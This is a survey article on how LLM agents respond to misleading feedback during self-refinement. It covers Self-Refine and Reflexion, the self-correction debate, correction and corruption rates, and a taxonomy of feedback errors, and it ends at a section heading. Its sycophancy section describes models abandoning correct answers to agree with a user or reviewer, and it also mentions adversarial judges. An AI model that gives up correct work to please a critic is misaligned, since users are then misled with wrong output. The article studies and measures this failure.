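# Robustness of LLM agents to misleading feedback during self-refinement

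## How agents revise their work after feedback

A language-model agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over several steps, often with tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine. It usually produces a first version, receives comments on it and revises it one or more times, a process researchers call self-refinement. The comments may come from the agent itself, a second model, a user or a tool, and some of them are wrong. Robustness to misleading feedback is an agent's ability to keep correct work correct when it receives a wrong comment, while still repairing real mistakes when they are pointed out.

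### One round, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The agent writes one line that returns n(n+1)/2. This is correct. For n = 4, it returns 10, which equals 1+2+3+4. A reviewer then wrongly comments that the formula counts one number too many and should be n(n−1)/2. The comment sounds plausible because it is specific and describes an off-by-one error, which programmers often make. If the agent follows it, the function returns 6 for n = 4. One cycle of feedback and revision is called a round, and the next round starts from the broken version.

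Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the loop down as three calls to a model M:

- y₀ = M(write, x)
- fₜ = M(criticise, x, yₜ)
- yₜ₊₁ = M(revise, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Here x is the task, yₜ is the version after t rounds and fₜ is the feedback on that version. "Write", "criticise" and "revise" stand for three prompts with worked examples. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop, and the last version is the answer.

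The third call includes the whole history so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes, but this means the model also rereads any wrong criticism in every later round. The prompts also instruct the model to specify in its feedback which passage to change and how. This helps when the feedback is right. In a task of rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback and 31.2 with generic feedback. The bad advice about the sum also specifies both a passage and a change.

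### Who criticises, and what the agent keeps

In Self-Refine, one model writes, criticises and revises, and it keeps earlier drafts and comments only in the prompt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score into a written lesson for the next attempt. In one simulated household task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It went for the mug first and failed, stored the lesson that it should find the lamp first, and succeeded on the second attempt. Shinn and colleagues kept only the last one to three lessons because a prompt has limited room. The home-automation agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses this design and also stores at most three lessons.

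The evaluator used different information for each task. For questions about Wikipedia articles, it compared the agent's answer with the correct one. For household tasks, a hand-written rule flagged an attempt when the agent got stuck repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six unit tests, which run code on a known input and check the result, and ran its own code against them.

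The tests that the model wrote for its own code in Reflexion were often wrong. Code that failed them was actually correct 59% of the time on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 40% of the time on HumanEval, another Python benchmark. Code that passed was wrong 16% of the time on MBPP and 1% of the time on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues preferred false failures to false passes, since an agent can notice that a test is wrong and leave the code alone, whereas a false pass ends the loop with a wrong submission. Reflexion raised accuracy on HumanEval from 80% to 91% but lowered it on MBPP from 80% to 77%, which fits that view.

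In a generator-judge workflow, one model writes and revises a response, and a second model, the judge, criticises it. Judge agents have become a key component of agent systems, according to *JAF* (2026), and in most current designs a judge sees only the response it is judging. The workflow doesn't specify what the generator stores, but the generator needs at least the current draft and the latest comment. A separate judge may catch what the generator missed, but the generator then depends on a judge whose reliability it may be unable to check. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* that a judge may invent facts, show bias or act as an adversary.

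### Feedback from inside the model and from outside it

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes internal feedback, which relies only on the model's existing knowledge, from external feedback, which draws on a person, another model, a tool or a knowledge source. Much of the later literature uses this distinction. The paper calls revision based on internal feedback alone intrinsic self-correction. In the example of the sum, asking the model to reread n(n+1)/2 provides only internal feedback. Running the function with n = 4 and comparing the result with 1+2+3+4 provides external feedback, and this single test shows which of the two formulas is correct.

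Some feedback is partly external and partly generated by the model. When Reflexion runs a test that the model wrote, the code is actually executed, but the expected value comes from the model, and correct code can fail the test if that value is wrong. External feedback can also be unreliable, for example when it comes from a confused user.

Even a flawed check can help an agent revise its work. Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. It solved 60% on the first try, 68% with full Reflexion, and 52% when it reflected without tests. Without tests, it had no signal that a program was already correct, so it kept editing, and some of the edits made programs worse.

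### The early dispute over self-correction

In one of the first reports, from 2023, Madaan and colleagues tested self-refinement on seven tasks and found an average gain of about 20 percentage points over one-pass generation. In dialogue, the preference score for GPT-4's replies rose from 25.4% without refinement to 74.6% with it. Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4's score rising only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the math problems was that everything looked good. The gain in mathematics rose above five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

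Later that year, Huang and colleagues tested how much of the reported progress in reasoning depended on oracle labels. Some experiments, including Reflexion's question-answering runs, had used these labels to stop the loop once an answer was correct, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the labels but fell to 74.7% after two rounds without them. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% without the labels. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single round without them. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning, so GPT-3.5 introduced more errors than it corrected.

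They also criticized the comparisons. Revision takes extra model calls, and majority voting made better use of them. With nine responses each, voting scored 88.2% on GSM8K, while a debate among copies of the model scored 83.0%. Part of Self-Refine's gain also came from a weak first prompt. On a task that required writing text with a given list of concepts, a fuller first prompt scored 81.8% on its own, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

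*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found no major work in which prompted self-feedback improved answers to general tasks under fair conditions. Models revised well when they had reliable feedback, but the main difficulty was producing it. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than solving, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can verify one name at a time.

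*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that models can correct themselves without external feedback if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero, which removes almost all randomness from sampling. These conditions are not always enough. Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, with a prompt that allowed that the answer could be right or wrong, and accuracy still fell, slightly for GPT-4-Turbo and steeply for Llama-2.

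### Why rereading can make things worse

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 3,270 yes/no questions and followed every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, changed 58.8% of its correct answers, compared with 11.3% for GPT-4o and 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering.

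The question "Are you sure?" is neutral on its face, but when the researchers measured how strongly Llama-3-8B favoured the right answer at each layer, the pattern was similar to the one after "You are wrong." They also measured which part of the conversation most influenced the final answer. When a model abandoned a correct answer, the strongest influence was most often the request to reconsider, ahead of the original question. Longer tasks failed in a different way. In the simulated household, GPT-4o failed on 76.6% of the tasks it had first completed, and in failed attempts the model often planned repeatedly without acting.

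Whether a model flags an error also depends on where the error appears to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning, then presented the same claim as a user's message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the error in its own reasoning, but flagged it 86.7% of the time as a memory entry. Relabelling the error significantly raised the flagging rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. The effect sizes are rough because each combination had only 30 problems, and the models often reached the correct answer without flagging the bad step. Still, some of the models' apparent inability to catch their own errors seems to come from the chat format.

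Models that are more accurate at a task are not necessarily better at correcting their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek answered 94% of the questions correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% and Claude 29.1%. This may be because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to fix. The models did worse when given their own guesses about where the error lay, with Claude's correction rate falling to 12.8%, which suggests that a model's own hints can mislead it.

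*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a loop in which the model checks its answers, and those it does not approve go through another round. The models' overall checking accuracy stayed between 70% and 87%, but they became worse at recognising the correct answers still in the loop. Part of this decline is probably due to selection, since the model has already misjudged any correct answer that remains. Overall, the loop corrected more answers than it made wrong.

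In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that self-correction improved the pooled results on every benchmark. The gains were large and consistent on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find and easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on these puzzles, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of them. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, that share reached 13.25%. In the word game Codenames, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. These results contradict the general claim from 2023 that models cannot correct themselves, but they fit fairly well with the explanation behind it, that self-correction depends on whether the model can judge its own answer.

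### Misleading feedback, sycophancy and the agent's dilemma

Misleading feedback is feedback that, if the agent follows it, makes correct work wrong or leaves wrong work unfixed. The reviewer's motive does not matter. The reviewer who recommended n(n−1)/2 may have miscounted, had another function in mind or wanted to sabotage the program, but the function returns 6 in every case. Praise for broken code is also misleading. So is a bad comment that the agent rejects, because the definition depends on what would happen if the agent followed it. Otherwise, a very robust agent would seem never to have received misleading feedback. "Are you sure?" is a borderline case because it asserts nothing for the agent to follow, but a model that treats it as a flat denial may still drop a correct answer.

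Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a person at the expense of accuracy. Misleading feedback is a property of the message, and it can cause mistakes without sycophancy, as when an agent rewrites good code because it failed a faulty test. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that most chat models trust a user's statement over their own on the same matter. In their own experiments, however, the models adopted a wrong claim from outside at most 3.3% of the time, except when instructed to trust it without checking.

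Critics are sometimes right, so telling an agent to stand firm is not a simple fix for misleading feedback. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose program passes all 153 tests. The user replies, "No, that's wrong. Redo it." The user may have found a real bug, changed a requirement or misread a correct result, and the message would be the same in each case. The agent rewrites the program and breaks three tests, which Bui calls a false reversal. An agent told to stand firm risks the opposite error, a missed correction, when the complaint is valid. Passing all 153 tests is good evidence that the program is correct, but the user may have found a case the tests don't cover.

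## Two rates that measure robustness to feedback

False reversals and missed corrections are separate errors, so it takes two numbers to measure them. An evaluator scores each output before and after a round of feedback and sorts the tasks into four groups:

| | Correct after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | C₁₁ (kept) | C₁₀ (corrupted) |
| **Wrong before** | C₀₁ (corrected) | C₀₀ (still wrong) |

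The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong outputs that are correct after revision. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of initially correct outputs that are wrong after revision:

- c = C₀₁ / (C₀₁ + C₀₀)
- γ = C₁₀ / (C₁₀ + C₁₁)

According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), a fair count requires the evaluator to score the same tasks both times with the same pass-or-fail rule, such as a reference answer or a set of unit tests. The model, its instructions and the kind of information it receives also have to stay fixed. A judge's verdict can't replace the second score, because it records whether the judge accepted an answer, not whether the answer was correct. The rates depend on this whole setup, so the same model can have quite different rates on other tasks or with another reviewer.

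### From the two rates to a gain or a loss

Let p₀ be baseline success, the share of tasks that are correct before feedback, and p₁ the share that are correct afterwards. A share 1 − p₀ of the tasks starts out wrong, and revision corrects a fraction c of them. A share p₀ starts out correct, and revision breaks a fraction γ of them. The change in success is therefore

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

This is an identity. It only restates the four counts, so it holds exactly for any set of tasks. Revision raises success when the first term is larger than the second, which gives the break-even condition:

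c > γ × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

The multiplier on γ is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one, which is 3 at p₀ = 0.75 and 19 at p₀ = 0.95. With 100 tasks and a baseline of 0.95, revision can gain at most five tasks and can lose 95. At that baseline, if γ is above 1/19 (about 5.3%), even an agent that corrects all its errors ends up worse off. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (April 2026), Liu and Meng independently reached the same threshold, c/γ > p₀/(1 − p₀), and they advise another round only when this inequality holds.

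*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same identity and measures both rates in open-weight models that revised their answers without outside feedback. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and the 70B model only 5.4%. Yet the 8B model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points while the 70B model's fell by 1.1, because the 8B model started at 17.4% and the 70B model at 89.3%. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark.

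### The same two models with opposite results

Reitich's main experiment used 500 arithmetic problems and two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model first solved the problems alone, then solved them again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt and no instruction to check it.

With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (c = 0.395) but abandoned 114 of its 419 correct ones (γ = 0.272). Even correcting all 81 wrong answers would not have made up for the 114 it abandoned. In the reverse pairing, Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852. It corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers (c = 0.804) and abandoned 10 of its 173 correct ones (γ = 0.058).

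Mistral solved only about a third of these problems on its own, so most of the solutions that Llama 3.2 received were probably wrong. A wrong solution counts as misleading feedback even though it isn't a criticism. The experiment doesn't show that Llama 3.2 is more easily misled than Mistral, because Mistral had far fewer correct answers to lose and a better helper.

Studies that report only accuracy before and after revision leave out both rates. Reitich reexamined a result from Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 correct answers out of 200 after one round of self-correction. The model therefore broke eight more answers than it corrected. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so it corrected between zero and nine and broke between eight and 17. That puts γ, the share of correct answers it broke, between 4.2% and 8.9%, but c, the share of wrong answers it corrected,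 could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the run with oracle labels, GPT-4 couldn't lose a correct answer, so it must have corrected exactly four to reach 195.

The rates also depend on what the prompt includes besides the model's own draft. In another of Reitich's tests, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their unit tests. It broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also included material that Mistral had written for the task. The test included no failing programs, so it didn't measure whether the same material helps fix them.

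Rates estimated on one set of tasks can also predict poorly on another. Reitich estimated c and γ on an equal mix of arithmetic problems from five levels of complexity, then used them to predict success on new problems. For Mistral with Llama 3.2's solutions, the average error was 0.8 percentage points when the new problems had the same mix and 7.1 points when they all came from a single level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the single-level error to 3.8 points.

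### What happens over many rounds

If c and γ stay the same from one round to the next, they determine success after any number of rounds. Each round keeps a fraction 1 − γ of the correct outputs and corrects a fraction c of the wrong ones:

pₜ = (1 − γ)pₜ₋₁ + c(1 − pₜ₋₁)

Gains and losses cancel out when success reaches p\* = c / (c + γ). Subtracting p\* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance from this level by 1 − c − γ. After t rounds, then,

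pₜ = p\* − (1 − c − γ)ᵗ (p\* − p₀)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They call c the critique score and 1 − γ the confidence level.

An agent with p₀ = 0.9, c = 0.4 and γ = 0.1 keeps 0.81 of the tasks correct in the first round and corrects another 0.04, so its success rate falls to 0.85. The second round lowers it to 0.825, and each round halves the distance to the limit of 0.8. An agent with the same rates that started at 0.5 would rise to 0.65 and then 0.725, approaching the same limit. This limit is also the break-even baseline, so another round helps an agent below it and harms one above it.

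Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and compared the predicted curve with five actual rounds. The two were close across eight models, although the researchers didn't run every model on all eight datasets. Llama3-8B ended at about the same accuracy whether they set its starting accuracy to 0%, 100% or something in between. As in the example above, Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell round by round towards its limit when the prompt was "Are you sure?"

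Constant rates are a more reasonable assumption in that experiment than in most agent loops. Yang and colleagues passed only the latest answer to the next round, while many agents also reread old drafts and comments. The feedback may also change over the rounds, for instance when a reviewer finds the obvious bugs first and then starts to guess.

Even with identical feedback, c tends to fall from round to round because the agent fixes the easy errors first. Suppose ten outputs are wrong, and the agent has an 80% chance of fixing each of five and no chance of fixing the others. In the first round it fixes about four, so c is about 0.4. Only one of the remaining six is fixable, so c drops to about 0.13 in the second round.

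Program repair seems to work much like this. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models often fixed syntax and runtime errors quickly, while logic errors persisted. Models without built-in reasoning stopped improving early, but reasoning models kept improving. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten repair attempts. The first attempt produced 53% of the total gain in tests passed. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first draft for the same task had passed. Of the programs that never recovered, roughly 38% to 49% never changed during the ten attempts.

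The formula is therefore most useful for the next round or two. For a longer loop, it is safer to follow Reitich's advice and record which outputs changed at every step.

### Why a low corruption rate is not enough

A low γ means that misleading feedback rarely breaks an agent's correct work, but it isn't enough to define robustness, because an agent that never changes anything has γ = 0 and leaves every error in place. Zhang found a real example in OLMo-3-7B, which answered the same 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly before and after revision. The model had to choose between keeping and changing each answer, and the procedure kept the answer whenever the choice was unclear. It kept 1,301 answers, 432 of them by default, and corrected none of its 786 errors.

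Methods with almost the same γ can also correct very different shares of wrong answers. *BiVerify* (2026) compares three ways of checking and revising mathematical answers, all starting from the same 543 correct and 647 wrong ones. They broke 20, 23 and 22 of the correct answers, about 4% each. ProgCo, which checks answers with programs, corrected 9.4% of the wrong ones, a variant called ProgCo-Py corrected 12.2%, and the BiVerify method corrected 40.3%. Ranking the methods by γ alone would put ProgCo slightly ahead of the other two.

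Recent models still often have low correction rates. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), Self-Refine made only 4.5% of correct answers wrong across four models, but it corrected just 17.3% of wrong ones. It corrected 10.0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's errors, while the paper's own method corrected 38.5%, so the model could fix many more errors than it did with Self-Refine.

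Bui therefore scores both kinds of error together. With γ measured on correct work that receives mistaken criticism, and c on wrong work that receives valid criticism, the two scores are

- balanced accuracy = ((1 − γ) + c) / 2
- expected cost = (k₁γ + k₂(1 − c)) / 2

Here k₁ is the penalty for breaking something that worked and k₂ is the penalty for leaving a real defect. Bui applies these to each requirement of a task separately, so a needless edit that leaves a requirement satisfied doesn't count as a false reversal.

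An agent that ignores all feedback has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. So does one that successfully follows every comment, good or bad, because both its rates are 1. The agent from the earlier example, with c = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, scores 0.65. Its expected cost is lower than that of an agent that ignores all feedback as long as k₁/k₂ is below c/γ, which here is 4. If breaking working code is ten times as bad as missing a bug, ignoring all feedback has the lower expected cost.

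Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, gave OpenAI models a physics question, an invented earlier answer and a user's objection to that answer. Their "benefit" index has the same form as balanced accuracy. It averages how often a model accepts a correct objection and how often it keeps a correct answer, and they treat 0.5 as neutral. Because the earlier answer is invented, the evaluator can test both situations on every question, including those the model would always get right or always get wrong by itself.

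Plain accuracy has a related weakness when one kind of case dominates. *LUCID* (2026) tested ways to correct models' ratings of reasoning steps as sound or unsound. The methods tuned for accuracy, including a rule that rates every step as sound, detected no unsound steps.

Balanced accuracy has a limit of its own, which is that it leaves out the baseline. The following table applies the formula to some of the results above:

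| Source | Model or method | p₀ | c | γ | Change in success | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reitich | Llama 3.2 with Mistral's solutions | 83.8% | 39.5% | 27.2% | −16.4 points | 0.56 |
| Reitich | Mistral with Llama 3.2's solutions | 34.6% | 80.4% | 5.8% | +50.6 points | 0.87 |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points | 0.58 |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points | 0.65 |
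| Zhang | OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K | 40.4% | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| *BiVerify* | ProgCo | 45.6% | 9.4% | 3.7% | +3.4 points | 0.53 |
| *BiVerify* | BiVerify | 45.6% | 40.3% | 4.1% | +20.1 points | 0.68 |

Llama-3.1-70B has a higher balanced accuracy than Llama-3.1-8B, but it lost accuracy where the smaller model gained. Balanced accuracy gives correct and wrong work equal weight, as if p₀ were always 0.5. That suits a comparison of how well agents tell good advice from bad. To decide whether to let an agent revise at all, one also needs the baseline and the costs. Zhang's version puts a price λ on each corruption, relative to the value of a correction. If the extra computation is free, revision pays when

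c/γ > λ × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

Zhang's experiments cover only λ = 1, which gives the ordinary break-even condition. When feedback comes from users, the right-hand side should be the odds that a complaint is mistaken. These may be lower than p₀/(1 − p₀), since people have more reason to complain about work that is wrong.

### Correct feedback does not guarantee a correction

A low c can mean that the feedback was poor or that the model couldn't use it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) separates the two by telling five models only whether their answer to a four-option question was correct. This raised accuracy over ordinary self-reflection by 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) to 7.4 points (GPT-4o). The rate of recovery from answers marked as wrong varied by model. A model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three recovers 33.3% of the time, so a c of one third on such questions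 is not evidence of understanding. In further tests with up to five passes, revisions after the first brought almost no gain.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models much better feedback. A feedback model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. It explained why each failed attempt was wrong, and a filter removed the final answer from its comments. The solver had up to ten rounds and stopped as soon as it was right, so γ was zero by design. If c is constant and above zero, the formula for repeated rounds predicts that success will approach 100%.

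Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the researchers estimated an ideal user of the feedback would reach. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15–25% below that level. Part of the shortfall from 100% came from the feedback, which was sometimes wrong or unclear even though it was written with access to the answer. But another model classified the problems that Claude 3.7 had still not solved on four benchmarks, and attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. In a sample, its labels agreed with those of human annotators 96% of the time.

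Detailed feedback did help Llama-4-Maverick, which reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Sampling 25 new answers and discarding those the model had already tried also helped, but not enough to close the gap. The researchers looked for a cause but found no clear link with the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

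These were models from early 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 do far better on at least one kind of task. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing short texts that had to follow program-checkable rules, such as an exact word count or a list of required words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. The average final success rate ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures include first drafts that were already correct, so they aren't correction rates.

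Size didn't explain the differences well. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 72.6%. The 8B model's success might have come from better first drafts, so the researchers had it and three other models of similar or somewhat larger size revise identical drafts to an exact length. The 8B model still succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than the others. Some models barely responded to the feedback. When the requested change was anything between ten words fewer and 20 words more, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero.

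Depending on the type of rule, between 78.7% and 90.2% of failed runs also contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft, and runs that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. This is another reason not to expect a constant c. Deleting the earlier conversation increased how often models broke out of this repetition, by 42.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points, respectively, because most of the new drafts still broke a rule.

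## What can be wrong with a piece of feedback

Correction and corruption rates measure how an agent responds to feedback, but they don't identify what was wrong with the feedback. For that, it helps to split a message into four parts:

- the verdict, which is whether the work is right or wrong
- the diagnosis, which is where the error lies and what causes it
- the evidence, such as a test result, a calculation or a quotation
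- the proposed fix

The reviewer who objected to n(n+1)/2 gave a verdict (wrong), a diagnosis (it counts one number too many) and a fix (use n(n−1)/2), but no evidence. Many messages have fewer parts. "No, that's wrong. Redo it" contains only a verdict, and a failed test usually gives a verdict and evidence but no diagnosis.

### Six classes of error

A reviewer can reject correct work, with false reasons or with none, or approve wrong work. When the verdict is right, the diagnosis or the fix may still be wrong. Evidence can be true and still mislead, either because it describes another version of the work or because it covers too little of the current one. This gives six classes:

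| Class | Example for a function that should add up 1 to n | Controlled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict without a reason | The code returns n(n+1)/2. "This is wrong." | Yes |
| Wrong verdict with false reasons | The code returns n(n+1)/2. "It counts one number too many." | Yes |
| Right verdict, wrong diagnosis or fix | The code returns n(n−1)/2. "Wrong. The division loses a remainder, so round up." | Few, mostly indirect |
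| True evidence about another version | The code now returns n(n+1)/2. "For n = 4 it returned 6", from a run before the repair. | Yes |
| True but insufficient evidence | The code returns n² − n + 1. "It passes for n = 1 and n = 2." | Mostly of how often it occurs |
| False approval | The code returns n(n−1)/2. "Looks good." | Partly |

These classes of faulty feedback overlap. An outdated failure report also gives a wrong verdict on the current code, and weak tests often lead to false approval. Recording where the mistake began is still useful because the remedies differ. Rerunning the tests shows when a failure report is outdated, but it doesn't show when the tests cover too little, because they simply pass again.

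This scheme isn't standard, because the field has no agreed taxonomy of feedback errors. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), an early survey, sorts feedback by what it corrects, its source, its format, and when and how the model uses it. The FeedbackEval benchmark, which *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) replicates, compares test results, compiler messages, simulated human reviews and generic requests for a repair. Every program in the benchmark starts out broken, so it can't measure how often feedback makes a correct program wrong.

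Researchers who have studied errors in feedback classify them differently. In a sample of feedback on dialogue, Madaan and colleagues counted 25% as incorrect, 30% as generic and 10% as wrongly scored. *Self-Contrast* (2024) had a model evaluate the same answer several times and sorted the results into accurate, stubbornly wrong, inconsistent and overconfident. Jiang and colleagues put incorrect feedback, ambiguous feedback and feedback that misses the key step into one category. "Incorrect feedback" can therefore mean a false verdict in one paper and a bad fix in another, which makes their results hard to pool. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues recommended that researchers analyse feedback quality in more detail, as well as the final answers.

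### Bare verdicts in chemistry

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) tested feedback that gave a verdict without reasons. They trained Resonance-8B, a small open model, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. In stage 1 it learned from a larger model's explanations, and in stage 2 from its own correct answers. In stage 3, preference optimization trained it to favour its correct answers over its incorrect ones.

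After each stage, the researchers collected the model's answers to 5,000 test reactions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, with the same message. The model saw its previous answer but not the reasoning behind it. The table gives the rates after stages 1, 2 and 3, averaged over eight replies per reaction:

| Message | Correct answers lost (γ) | Wrong answers corrected (c) |
|---|---|---|
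| Neutral request to review the answer | 5.7%, 3.2%, 3.6% | 1.3%, 1.1%, 1.8% |
| There may be an issue | 10.6%, 7.8%, 11.7% | 2.8%, 2.9%, 3.9% |
| The answer is wrong | 31.0%, 21.5%, 32.3% | 6.3%, 6.0%, 6.4% |
| An evaluator marked the answer wrong | 26.6%, 19.9%, 30.1% | 5.2%, 5.6%, 5.8% |
| The answer is correct | 2.5%, 1.9%, 2.6% | 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.7% |
| No message, new attempt | 41.8%, 28.0%, 25.1% | 17.2%, 17.7%, 17.4% |

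When told its answer was wrong, the model dropped 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Its balanced accuracies were 0.38, 0.42 and 0.37, all below the 0.5 of an agent that ignores every message. The 6% excludes wrong answers that the model replaced with other wrong answers, so the model may have changed its wrong answers much more often than that. Attributing the verdict to an evaluator made it slightly less effective.

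Compared with the neutral request, the false and true complaints together lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after stage 1, 4.1 after stage 2 and 9.2 after stage 3. Higher initial accuracy explains much of the increase between stages 1 and 3, which Aneesh and colleagues interpret as growing fragility. The model lost almost the same share of its correct answers after both stages, but its initial accuracy had risen from 28.7% to 41.6%, so it had more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. With the stage 1 rates and the stage 3 initial accuracy, the identity for the change in success already gives a loss of 7.6 points. The evidence for fragility is stronger between stages 2 and 3, where initial accuracy rose by only 2.7 points while γ rose by half, from 21.5% to 32.3%. The researchers trained each stage only once, so the increase in γ could be peculiar to that run.

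Telling the model that its answer was correct raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points, mainly because the model dropped fewer correct answers. When the answer is wrong, the same message is false approval. It did little damage here, but the model corrected at most 1.8% of its wrong answers after a neutral request, so false approval could prevent few corrections. It could do much more damage to the accuracy of an agent that is good at finding its own mistakes.

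The model may also have abandoned some answers because of the instruction that accompanied the verdict, rather than the verdict itself. The message that the answer was wrong included an instruction to find the flaw in the reasoning and give the correct product, while the neutral request explicitly allowed the model to keep its answer.

These messages gave no reasons. Reitich's experiment, in which Llama 3.2 lost accuracy after reading Mistral's worked solutions, comes closer to testing false reasons. A reviewer can also invent evidence or retrieve a real document that seems to support a false criticism.

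### What details add to a correct verdict

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much a diagnosis and a fix add when the verdict is right. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard requests, such as programming problems and logic puzzles, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one small error in each. One type of error removes a crucial detail, such as the condition that makes a database command delete only inactive users instead of all users. Other types swap a name, reverse cause and effect, or invert a logical condition.

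Two models then revised the damaged answers with different amounts of feedback. The table gives the share of answers in which they fixed the planted error, according to a stronger model that knew what the error was:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

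Each detail added to the feedback helped, and the smaller model gained more. Even the bare verdict added about ten points to the score of Qwen3-8B, from which Aneesh and colleagues built Resonance-8B. The bare verdict probably helped more here because a single planted error in a strong answer is easier to find than one of the model's own mistakes.

All the starting answers were wrong and all the feedback was valid, so the experiment measures only c. It doesn't test whether γ also rises when false feedback becomes more specific. That could be tested by pairing undamaged answers with false complaints written at Don-Yehiya and colleagues' three levels of detail.

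### Right verdicts with wrong diagnoses or fixes

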